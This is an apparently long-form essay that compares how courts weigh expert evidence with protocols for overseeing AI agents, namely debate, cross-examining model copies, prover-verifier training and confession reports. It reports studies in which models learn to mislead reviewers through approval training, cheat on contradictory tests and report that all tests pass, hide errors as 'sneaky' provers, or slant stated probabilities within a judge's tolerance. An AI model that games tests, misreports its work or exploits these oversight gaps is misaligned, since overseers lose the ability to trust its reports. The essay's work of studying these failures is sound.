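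For a rare illness, large enough studies may never exist. If an exposure causes an otherwise unknown illness in one person in 10,000, a study of 3,000 exposed people has a 74 per cent chance of finding no cases. A judge who insists on such studies will reject some true claims and reward manufacturers that have never studied their products.

*Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) concerned a technician with a rare leukaemia who had worked with products containing benzene. His expert combined several kinds of evidence, including how benzene damages bone marrow cells and what it does in related leukaemias. The trial judge considered each piece separately, found each one inadequate, and excluded the opinion. An appeal court reversed this, because scientists often draw a sound conclusion from evidence that would be too weak piece by piece. (The technician eventually lost, because his other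 expert could not show that benzene had caused his own illness.)

Criminal courts have also kept good evidence out. For many years judges often refused to let psychologists testify about how eyewitnesses go wrong, reasoning that jurors already understood memory. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the convictions that courts later overturned on DNA evidence.

Defenders of strict gatekeeping also have good examples, and Bendectin is one of the best. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1983, largely because of the cost of lawsuits, and pregnant women in the United States had no approved drug for severe nausea until 2013, when the Food and Drug Administration approved a pill with the same two active ingredients. Silicone breast implants are another example. Juries awarded millions of dollars to women who blamed the implants for immune system diseases, and one manufacturer, Dow Corning,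 went bankrupt in 1995. Four years later, the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence of a link. An Oregon judge had already reached the same conclusion in 1996 by appointing independent scientists to advise him, which judges are allowed to do but rarely do.

On balance, the defenders seem right about Bendectin and the implants, where large studies existed and their results agreed. Their case is weaker for chemicals that nobody has studied, because we can conclude little from the lack of evidence.

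An overseer has two advantages over these judges. A judge must rule on the evidence that exists, but an overseer can often postpone the decision and run more tests. An overseer can also put the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer has to show that an agent handles refunds correctly, a lack of refund tests counts against the release, so the developer gains nothing by avoiding them.

Too much caution still does harm, which the overseer should measure. In the trial of 100 old repairs, the agent approved none of the 20 bad repairs, but only 60 of the 80 good ones. If a bad release does nineteen times as much harm as a needless delay, the 20 needless delays together do slightly more harm than one bad release, but far less than the 20 bad releases the agent stopped. A more lenient agent that approved all 80 good repairs and one bad one would have done slightly less harm.

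## Do cross-examination and exclusion help the person who decides?

When a judge admits weak expert evidence, the court has two further defences. The opposing lawyer can question the expert in front of the jury, and the judge can exclude particular items that are likely to mislead, or tell jurors to ignore them. Psychologists have tested both defences on mock jurors, and AI researchers have begun to test similar ones on people and models.

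### Better judgement or more doubt?

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In *Daubert*, Merrell Dow warned the Supreme Court that a looser test for admitting expert testimony would let junk science confuse juries. The Court answered that cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions were the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

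Questioning can make jurors better at telling sound studies from flawed ones, which is useful, or only more suspicious of both, which is not. Suppose jurors start out accepting 80 per cent of sound studies and 80 per cent of flawed ones. If questioning lowers their acceptance of flawed studies to 30 per cent and doesn't change their acceptance of sound ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. If it lowers both figures to 40 per cent, they have only become more suspicious.

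Margaret Bull Kovera, who also ran the experiments on judges, has studied these safeguards for three decades. Her review in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports mixed results. When a lawyer who understood the science asked about a missing control group, mock jurors took the flaw into account. Similar questions didn't help them evaluate a study that failed to measure what it claimed to, or an unreliable psychological test.

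Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes one failure of cross-examination, from Chorn and Kovera's 2019 study. A psychologist told 192 mock jurors about an intelligence test she had used. In some versions, she admitted under cross-examination that her results could be invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. Even this clear admission didn't help the jurors evaluate the test.

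Opposing experts mostly produced doubt in jurors. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read about a trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed, and in some versions the prosecution called its own expert. Jurors who heard from a second expert distrusted both and convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. In a later experiment, an opposing expert did help jurors when he used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws.

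A judge may not learn much from lawyers' objections either. Kovera and her colleagues asked lawyers whether they would try to exclude an opponent's expert, and 95 per cent said yes, regardless of the quality of the research. An objection that is equally likely whether the research is sound or flawed has a likelihood ratio of 1. Objections from an AI critic instructed always to find fault would be just as uninformative.

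Some experiments have had better results. In *Individual versus group decision making*, a mock-jury experiment from 2017, questions that exposed flaws made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly by making the jury's discussion more productive. Some of the earlier experiments may have failed because jurors decided without any discussion. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, found that jurors at a county courthouse thought a bite mark expert less credible after a lawyer asked how subjective his method was and what irrelevant information he had seen. Those jurors were right to doubt him, but the same questions might have hurt the credibility of an expert with a better method.

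New evidence seems to rebut an expert's claim more effectively than criticism does. In a mock trial with 1,716 adults, a defence expert either explained how fingerprint examiners go wrong, or examined the print himself and reported that it was unusable or came from someone else. All the rebuttals weakened the prosecution's evidence, but the new examinations weakened it most. This is another reason to have a second AI rerun the tests rather than only criticise the first agent's methods.

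### Questioning a copy

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, makes an opposing expert part of the oversight method. Each debater attacks a weak step in the other's argument, then a weak step in the defence of that step, until the judge has to settle only one small point. In theory, if the debaters are perfect, a judge who can check only short arguments can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose full solution would take far too long to read.

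Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI then tried debate with people. They used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to identify the honest debater more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. The early debates fell short because dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions or changed the subject. The researchers then made the debaters focus on one sub-claim at a time, but this let dishonest debaters exploit ambiguous words.

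Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says there are three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If his opponent challenges the first part, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each part is true if "between" includes 5, but he has counted 5 twice.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to stop this. A debater may question a separate copy of her opponent, which can't communicate with the copy in the debate. For example, she can ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, she can attack the addition, and if it says no, she can attack the second part. If her opponent later uses the other meaning, she can show the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the answers a debater quotes. With this change, perfect debaters can settle a larger class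 of problems, called NEXP.

Courts have long kept witnesses apart. In the biblical story of Susanna, Daniel separates two men who accuse her of adultery and asks each which tree she was under, and they name different trees. Rule 615 still lets a party ask that witnesses wait outside while others testify. An overseer can similarly give several fresh copies of an agent the same log and ask each what the agent meant by "safe". Different answers would show that the word was too vague to rely on. Matching answers would prove less, because the copies are prone to the same mistakes.

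### Debates about hidden texts

In the best-known early experiments, debaters argued over questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models. Debaters could quote from the story, and software checked that the quoted words appeared in it. Like the original-document rule, this check guarded against bad copying.

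Michael's team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and must argue for the wrong one half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. In Khan's experiment, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after debates and 60 per cent when they saw only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in Michael's human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage.

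Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked. A company often already has the code, the bills and the test log, but the hard part is working out what they prove.

### When does a critic help an AI judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this second situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this setup to consultancy, which had no critic. Unlike in the earlier experiments, no model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

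They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. The gains below are in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the answer themselves.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
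| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The critics helped mostly by reducing how often judges approved wrong answers. Judges in these pairings approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same gains on the programming problems.

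In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also stopped checking once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise what each side said and choose between them, as if the critic's objection were testimony. Five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more. A company can test for both in advance by giving the critic and the judge some answers it knows to be right or wrong.

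The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. An overseer would therefore probably benefit from one independent check but gain little from a long argument about it.

### People changed their minds more than models did

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, the judges could often test an objection themselves, for instance by working through an input that made the program fail. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which the judges had little except the debaters' word. The questions concerned ten scientific developments unfamiliar to most people. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Two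 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, in turns of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

The five experiments involved 507 human judges. In the main one, 41.3 per cent chose the right answer before the debate and 57.6 per cent chose it afterwards. With a single adviser who argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Still, the improvement within that group was statistically significant, and accuracy rose from below chance level to somewhat above it.

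Combining several people's answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Confidence was a reasonable guide, since people who reported at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time. People who had read the debate did not become more accurate after discussing it in small groups. This differs from the 2017 mock-jury result, in which the jurors had a specific flaw to discuss.

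Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be chance, and accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so a persuasive opponent had more chances to change a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Panels of identical models didn't fix this. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

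### Challenging one stated probability

Both experiments used short debates, but theorists have worked on tasks with far more steps than anyone could read. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. They wanted a method that would require a person to read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

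The difficulty is that people don't always give the same answer to a question of judgement. In their protocol, a model therefore states how likely people are to say yes, and a cross-examiner can challenge that figure:

1. Model A breaks its work into small yes-or-no steps. For each step, it states the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier steps.
2. A and its opponent, model B, jointly produce a random number that neither controls. The number settles the answer to that step, using A's stated probability.
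3. B may let the step stand, or stop the debate and say that the probability is wrong.
4. If B stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to people many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's figure. A loses if the two differ by more than a fixed tolerance, and wins if they don't.
5. If B never objects, the answer to the last step becomes the final answer.

Suppose one step is to decide whether a customer's contract allows the company to round up. A puts the share of careful readers who would say yes at 90 per cent. B puts it at about 60 and objects. The judge asks many readers, 62 per cent say yes, and A loses. Nobody has to look at the other steps. An honest model that follows the protocol will probably win on either side, even against an opponent with much more computing power. Once the models are in use, people need not judge at all, because A's output stands unless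 B objects.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it is very large. With the published constants, the judge must detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million samples of human judgement even when small errors have relatively little effect on the final answer. The proof shows that the approach can work in principle, but a practical version would need much looser tolerances. The approach also requires that A can write out its reasoning in a form that careful people could have checked in full.

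### Sampling an argument that is too big to check

A dishonest debater may produce an argument so large that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the flaw. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have B look for flaws by sampling. Suppose Alice claims that most papers on a question support her statistical method, and says that two-thirds of them do. If the true share is at most half, then at least a sixth of all the papers are ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks one at random from the two-thirds that she counted as support, and his chance of finding a false one is at least

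(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten such picks would expose her about 94 per cent of the time. If she instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, one false claim about a paper would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too fragile, so Alice has to find a sturdier one to avoid losing.

This is a sensible rule for claims that depend on human judgement. Suppose an agent says that all 52,000 of last month's bills were consistent with the customers' contracts. One bad bill would make that false, and a reviewer who reads a few hundred contracts would probably miss it. Suppose instead the agent says that at least 99 per cent were consistent. If that is false, a random check of 299 bills will very probably expose it. The arithmetic is the same as for error rates.

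Long chains of argument still take many attempts to check. If each claim depends on others, and Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, his chance over three levels is one in 64. He would need about 190 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of catching Alice. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions about human judgement.

### An honest debater can still steer

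Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater has some freedom in choosing the evidence that leads there. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Nobody disputes that hint, because the debaters weren't asked who was to blame.

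They analyse this in the protocol with stated probabilities, where the tolerance leaves room for hints. Suppose the judge accepts errors of up to 4 percentage points. A debater could then report 72 per cent whenever the honest figure is 70, and no single report would be far enough out to lose. Over thousands of steps, these small shifts can reveal a lot about a second question while hardly affecting the verdict on the first. (The proof measures how much information the debate reveals, which is different from showing that a reader would be persuaded.)

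The proposed remedy is to let the cross-examiner challenge an average as well as a single figure. Honest errors fall in both directions and mostly cancel, so their average over 100 steps should be close to zero, while the slanted reports would average 2 points too high. Checking the average over 100 steps can reveal a slant about a tenth as large as checking a single step can. But the judge has to do more work, and the method catches only a steady slant in the numbers, so it would not stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention.

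### Rule 403 and the name of a crime

Even true evidence can mislead jurors. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof. The word "substantially" means that evidence gets in if the balance is close.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged a man with assault and with having a gun after a conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction. The prosecutor refused because he wanted the jury to hear that the earlier crime was also an assault and had caused serious injury. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have kept the name of the crime out. The name added almost nothing to the proof that he had a conviction, and jurors might conclude from it that he was the sort of man who attacks people.

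The case for exclusion depends on how badly the fact-finder would misuse the evidence. Suppose the odds are even and an item of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, which should raise the probability to 67 per cent. If jurors would treat the ratio as 20, they would end up at 95 per cent, and excluding the item, which would leave them at 50 per cent, is the smaller error. If they would treat it as 3, they would end up at 75 per cent, and the judge should let them hear it. An overseer who wants to exclude a type of argument should therefore first measure how much it sways people.

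Sometimes evidence only needs to go to a different person. A letter from a pensioner who missed her rent because of an overcharge doesn't help a reviewer decide whether rounding caused the overcharges, but it may make the reviewer keen to approve the fix. The letter is relevant to whoever decides how much harm another billing mistake would do.

### Can people disregard what they have heard?

Jurors often hear inadmissible evidence before the judge can stop it, and the judge then tells them to disregard it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that every practising lawyer knew the power of such instructions was "unmitigated fiction". Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and that an instruction to ignore it didn't reliably remove the effect. Instructions worked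 better when the judge gave a reason.

Whether jurors ignore excluded evidence depends on why the judge excluded it. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors a murder case in which a secretly recorded telephone call incriminated the defendant. Jurors largely ignored the recording when the judge excluded it because it was barely audible, but they still let it influence them when he excluded it because the police had made it illegally. They seem to have cared about whether the evidence was accurate, and an illegal recording can be accurate.

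Judges also have trouble ignoring information they are supposed to disregard. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski (2005) gave judges hypothetical cases that contained such information, including what a party had said in settlement talks. Several kinds of it influenced their decisions, though the judges did set aside a confession that the police had obtained improperly. An overseer who tries to ignore the confident tone of an agent's report may therefore fail, so it is safer to have software remove that tone before the overseer reads the report.

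### Four ways to sway a reader

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an opponent's presence protects readers from rhetoric. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story in which two AI debaters accused different suspects. In most of the debates, one side used one of four methods:

- anchoring, which relies on the pull of whatever the reader hears first
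- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that made the argument sound more expert
- extra length

The side that used manipulation sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is good evidence that such rhetoric works. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study gives almost no evidence about which method works best.

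The 8.6-point figure may overstate the usual effect. Before the human study, Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They also rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent had no real chance to respond by pointing out padding or a false choice. But models trained to win might find more effective methods than these.

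The order of speeches mattered more than the rhetoric. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. People who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who did not. Telling everyone to look for physical evidence might not close that gap, because the people who mentioned it may have been better at the puzzles.

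### Cut it or warn about it?

O'Keefe's mediator would remove misleading arguments before the judge saw them, but the alternative is to leave them in and warn the judge. The detective study offers some support for warnings. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But nobody had warned them, and they answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they already disagreed with it.

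Wrongly warning about a sentence does less harm than wrongly removing it. If a mediator removes the only sentence about the six skipped refund tests, the overseer won't know to ask about them. If the mediator adds a mistaken warning instead, the overseer can still read the sentence and disagree with the warning. But vague warnings, like the opposing experts in the mock trials, may make people doubt sound and unsound claims alike.

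It seems best to remove what carries no evidence and to warn reviewers about the rest. Software can limit the length of each side's case, delete statements of confidence and translate jargon, which should leave the evidence intact. It can also show one side first to half of the reviewers and the other side first to the rest. This stops a debater from gaining by going first, though it won't make any reviewer more accurate.

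Fallacies are harder to exclude, because a mediator has to understand an argument to know that it is fallacious. A clumsy argument may also contain a sound point. A specific warning is better than exclusion here, because it gives the reader a reason to doubt the argument and something to check. For example, the mediator could write, "This assumes that the fault lies in either the rounding or the tax table. It could lie in both."

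### Rules for weighing evidence

Judges who hear disputes over professional licences and welfare benefits sit without a jury, so their position is much like an overseer's. *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, considers which rules of evidence they need. It describes a nurse who may lose her licence because a colleague, who can't testify, wrote in an email that she smelled of alcohol. A judge in Florida would admit the email, but a judge in Tennessee would exclude it as hearsay. In a 2023 survey of such judges, 47 per cent said they would rather let parties present everything, and 53 per cent said they wouldn't.

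The essay argues that exclusion makes little sense when a judge has to read an email to exclude it. But experienced judges are still prone to anchoring and hindsight bias, so the essay proposes rules of inference, which are rules for what judges should conclude from evidence. Law already has a few of these. For example, courts generally presume that a person missing for seven years is dead. The essay would add some everyday rules, such as "pics or it didn't happen".

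An overseer could use rules of the same kind:

- If the agent reports a test but supplies no log, treat the test as not run.
- If the agent edited a test and then passed it, ignore that pass until someone has reviewed the edit.
- If several sources trace back to one, count them as one.
- If a critic objects but gives you nothing to check, leave the odds where they were.

These rules don't require anyone to forget anything, and a reviewer can follow them without much knowledge of statistics. The essay concedes that nobody could write a rule for every inference, and recommends using rules for questions that recur or are especially difficult. It offers no experiment showing that they make judges more accurate. A company that reviews hundreds of similar reports could run one by giving half its reviewers the rules and comparing how many planted flaws each half notices.

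The essay also defends cross-examination for a reason unrelated to accuracy. People are more likely to accept a decision as fair if they could question the evidence against them, even when the judge could have weighed that evidence well enough alone. An overseer doesn't owe a billing agent this opportunity, but if the agent accuses a customer of making a false refund claim, she should be able to see the basis for the accusation and challenge it, however low the agent's error rate is.

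## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the format?

The completed form for the rounding report was useful because the agent admitted that it had edited one of the 212 tests. Suppose the developer now trains its agents on reviewers' ratings of such forms. Reviewers tend to reject forms that mention edited tests, so training makes those admissions rarer. The agents may learn to leave the tests alone or to stop reporting their edits, and nobody can tell from the forms which they learned.

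If reviewers distrust "none" in the section for evidence against the conclusion, training could also teach a model to put something harmless there, such as a misspelt comment in the code. A format that catches many errors when a company introduces it may therefore catch few a year later.

### Coached witnesses and paid experts

American lawyers routinely prepare their witnesses. They are not allowed to tell a witness to lie, but a witness who has practised an answer ten times can sound surer than her memory justifies. English criminal courts are stricter. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal said that nobody may coach a witness. The judges worried that even an honest witness might unconsciously sense which parts of her evidence don't quite fit.

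The court did allow lawyers to show witnesses the courtroom and explain the procedure. Telling an agent what each field of a form means is a bit like that, but rewarding it when reviewers approve its forms is much closer to coaching.

Expert witnesses face pressure from whoever pays them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on a law blog, describes three kinds of partisan expert. One is a hired gun, another unconsciously tries to be a good member of the team, and a third has fringe views that happen to suit the client. It is hard to tell them apart using records of real cases, because lawyers choose their experts.

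*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, a 2013 paper by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, reports an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average prosecution expert above about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

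The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures. In a form for AI claims, training on approval would likewise probably distort entries such as "limits" and "strength" first, because they leave far more room for interpretation than a count of passed tests.

A company can also get a partisan expert without any training, by trying three agents and keeping the one whose reports are most reassuring. A lawyer does the same when choosing an expert whose views suit the case.

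### What approval rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training on approval changes a model's answers. The models were small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
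|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved on any of the tasks. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of correct programs. Her approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.296, or about 3, before training and 0.90 ÷ 0.479, or about 1.9, after it. Her approval would be much weaker evidence that a program is correct, but a developer who tracked only approval would think the model had improved.

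Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which they chose to imitate the simple tests that reviewers usually write. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed the reviewers' own tests too, although those tests were not used in training. The programs were also harder to read. Reviewers spent slightly longer on them than on the untrained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

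When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the main cause. They also warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may miss the problem, since the answers can fool them too.

### "All tests pass" can be true

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave current models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no program could satisfy both. In one task, a function had to ignore punctuation when it looked for palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed, and that they must not edit the test file. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the file or wrote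 its program to pass the bad test.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600. The model's reasoning identified the conflict in 97 per cent of those 467 runs, but its report explained it clearly in only 30 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, altered its program to fit the bad test and reported that "all five tests pass". All five did pass, so software that compared this sentence with the test log would have accepted it.

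Disclosure varied widely between models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, cheated in 83 runs and clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them, so an overseer would usually have learned of the problem. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never clearly explained the conflict. The experiment can't show what caused this behavior, though developers commonly reward coding models for passing tests.

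When models were warned that a human auditor would review every file change, cheating fell from 97 to 75 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95 to 43 per cent for Kimi K3, but the other three models that cheated didn't respond. The effect was not significant in the test Ozer and Nti had planned in advance, which covered the first five models.

None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs when the researchers instead told them that the specification took priority, that they should leave the contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. An overseer usually won't know which conflict to mention, as the researchers did, but any form can at least state that reporting failure is acceptable.

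### Training the writer and the checker together

A model's developer can also reward answers that a weaker system is able to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

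1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the process repeats.

The two aims are *completeness* and *soundness*, which real models achieve only approximately. Completeness means that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

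Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model for correctness alone made its solutions long and eventually unintelligible, and people became worse at judging them. With prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. The sneaky solutions became harder to judge because their errors were smaller and better hidden, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A company could use such a sneaky model to generate realistic errors for testing its reviewers.

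The method lowers accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy in the earlier work at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct. The method also worked only with medium-sized verifiers. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing budget. Better settings might have fixed this, but the result is worrying for anyone who hopes to oversee systems far more capable than the verifier.

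Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss by first training a "solver" to get the right answer, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for being convincing when that answer is wrong. On small models, the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translated solutions scored 56.9, compared with 22.3 for a version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

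This division suits mathematics better than work reports. A proof is valid however its author found it, but a work report is partly a history of what the agent did. A translator rewarded for making a checkable case that rounding caused the overcharges would have no incentive to mention the edited test. Training would also have to give the verifier the agent's log and reward the translator for reporting its contents.

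*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from step to step and still skip something only a stronger model could fill in.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every strategy a prover might use from average error rates on a set of tasks. It describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method in which a fixed, human-written checker questions the model about each answer and must limit false acceptance whatever the prover does. Software that compares a report with a log the agent can't write to is a simple checker of this kind. Training the agent can't weaken this check, but it can lead the agent to put misleading claims in sentences the software doesn't check.

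### Statements against one's own interest

If training tends to remove admissions, a developer could try rewarding them. Courts have long given special treatment to statements that hurt the speaker. Under Rule 804(b)(3), a judge may admit hearsay from an unavailable speaker if the statement was so damaging to her, for example by exposing her to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it was true.

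Suppose a tenth of bookkeepers who steal later admit it in a letter to a friend, and one in a thousand honest bookkeepers writes such a letter. The letter has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100. Most thieves admit nothing, but the letter is still strong evidence because the consequences of confessing discourage honest people from doing so falsely. People do sometimes confess to crimes they didn't commit, especially under interrogation. In a criminal case, the rule therefore also requires corroboration if the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

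If a statement hurts the speaker, that is a reason to believe only the part that does the harm. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car, and he told an agent that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest doesn't cover the parts of a confession that don't incriminate the speaker. Naming a more important criminal might earn Harris a lighter sentence, and admitting his own part made the rest sound more believable.

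People often refuse to make damaging statements, and the Fifth Amendment protects their right to do so. Prosecutors can overcome a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may compel testimony if it uses neither the testimony nor anything derived from it against the witness. The witness can still go to prison for perjury, so immunity makes it safer to tell the truth and keeps the penalty for lying. But it also removes the risk to the speaker that made the bookkeeper's letter so credible. Judges commonly tell jurors to treat immunised witnesses with caution, partly because they may say whatever they think the prosecutor wants.

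### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar bargain for models. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, then receives a system message requesting a separate report. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a second model scores the report for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward the cheating earned.

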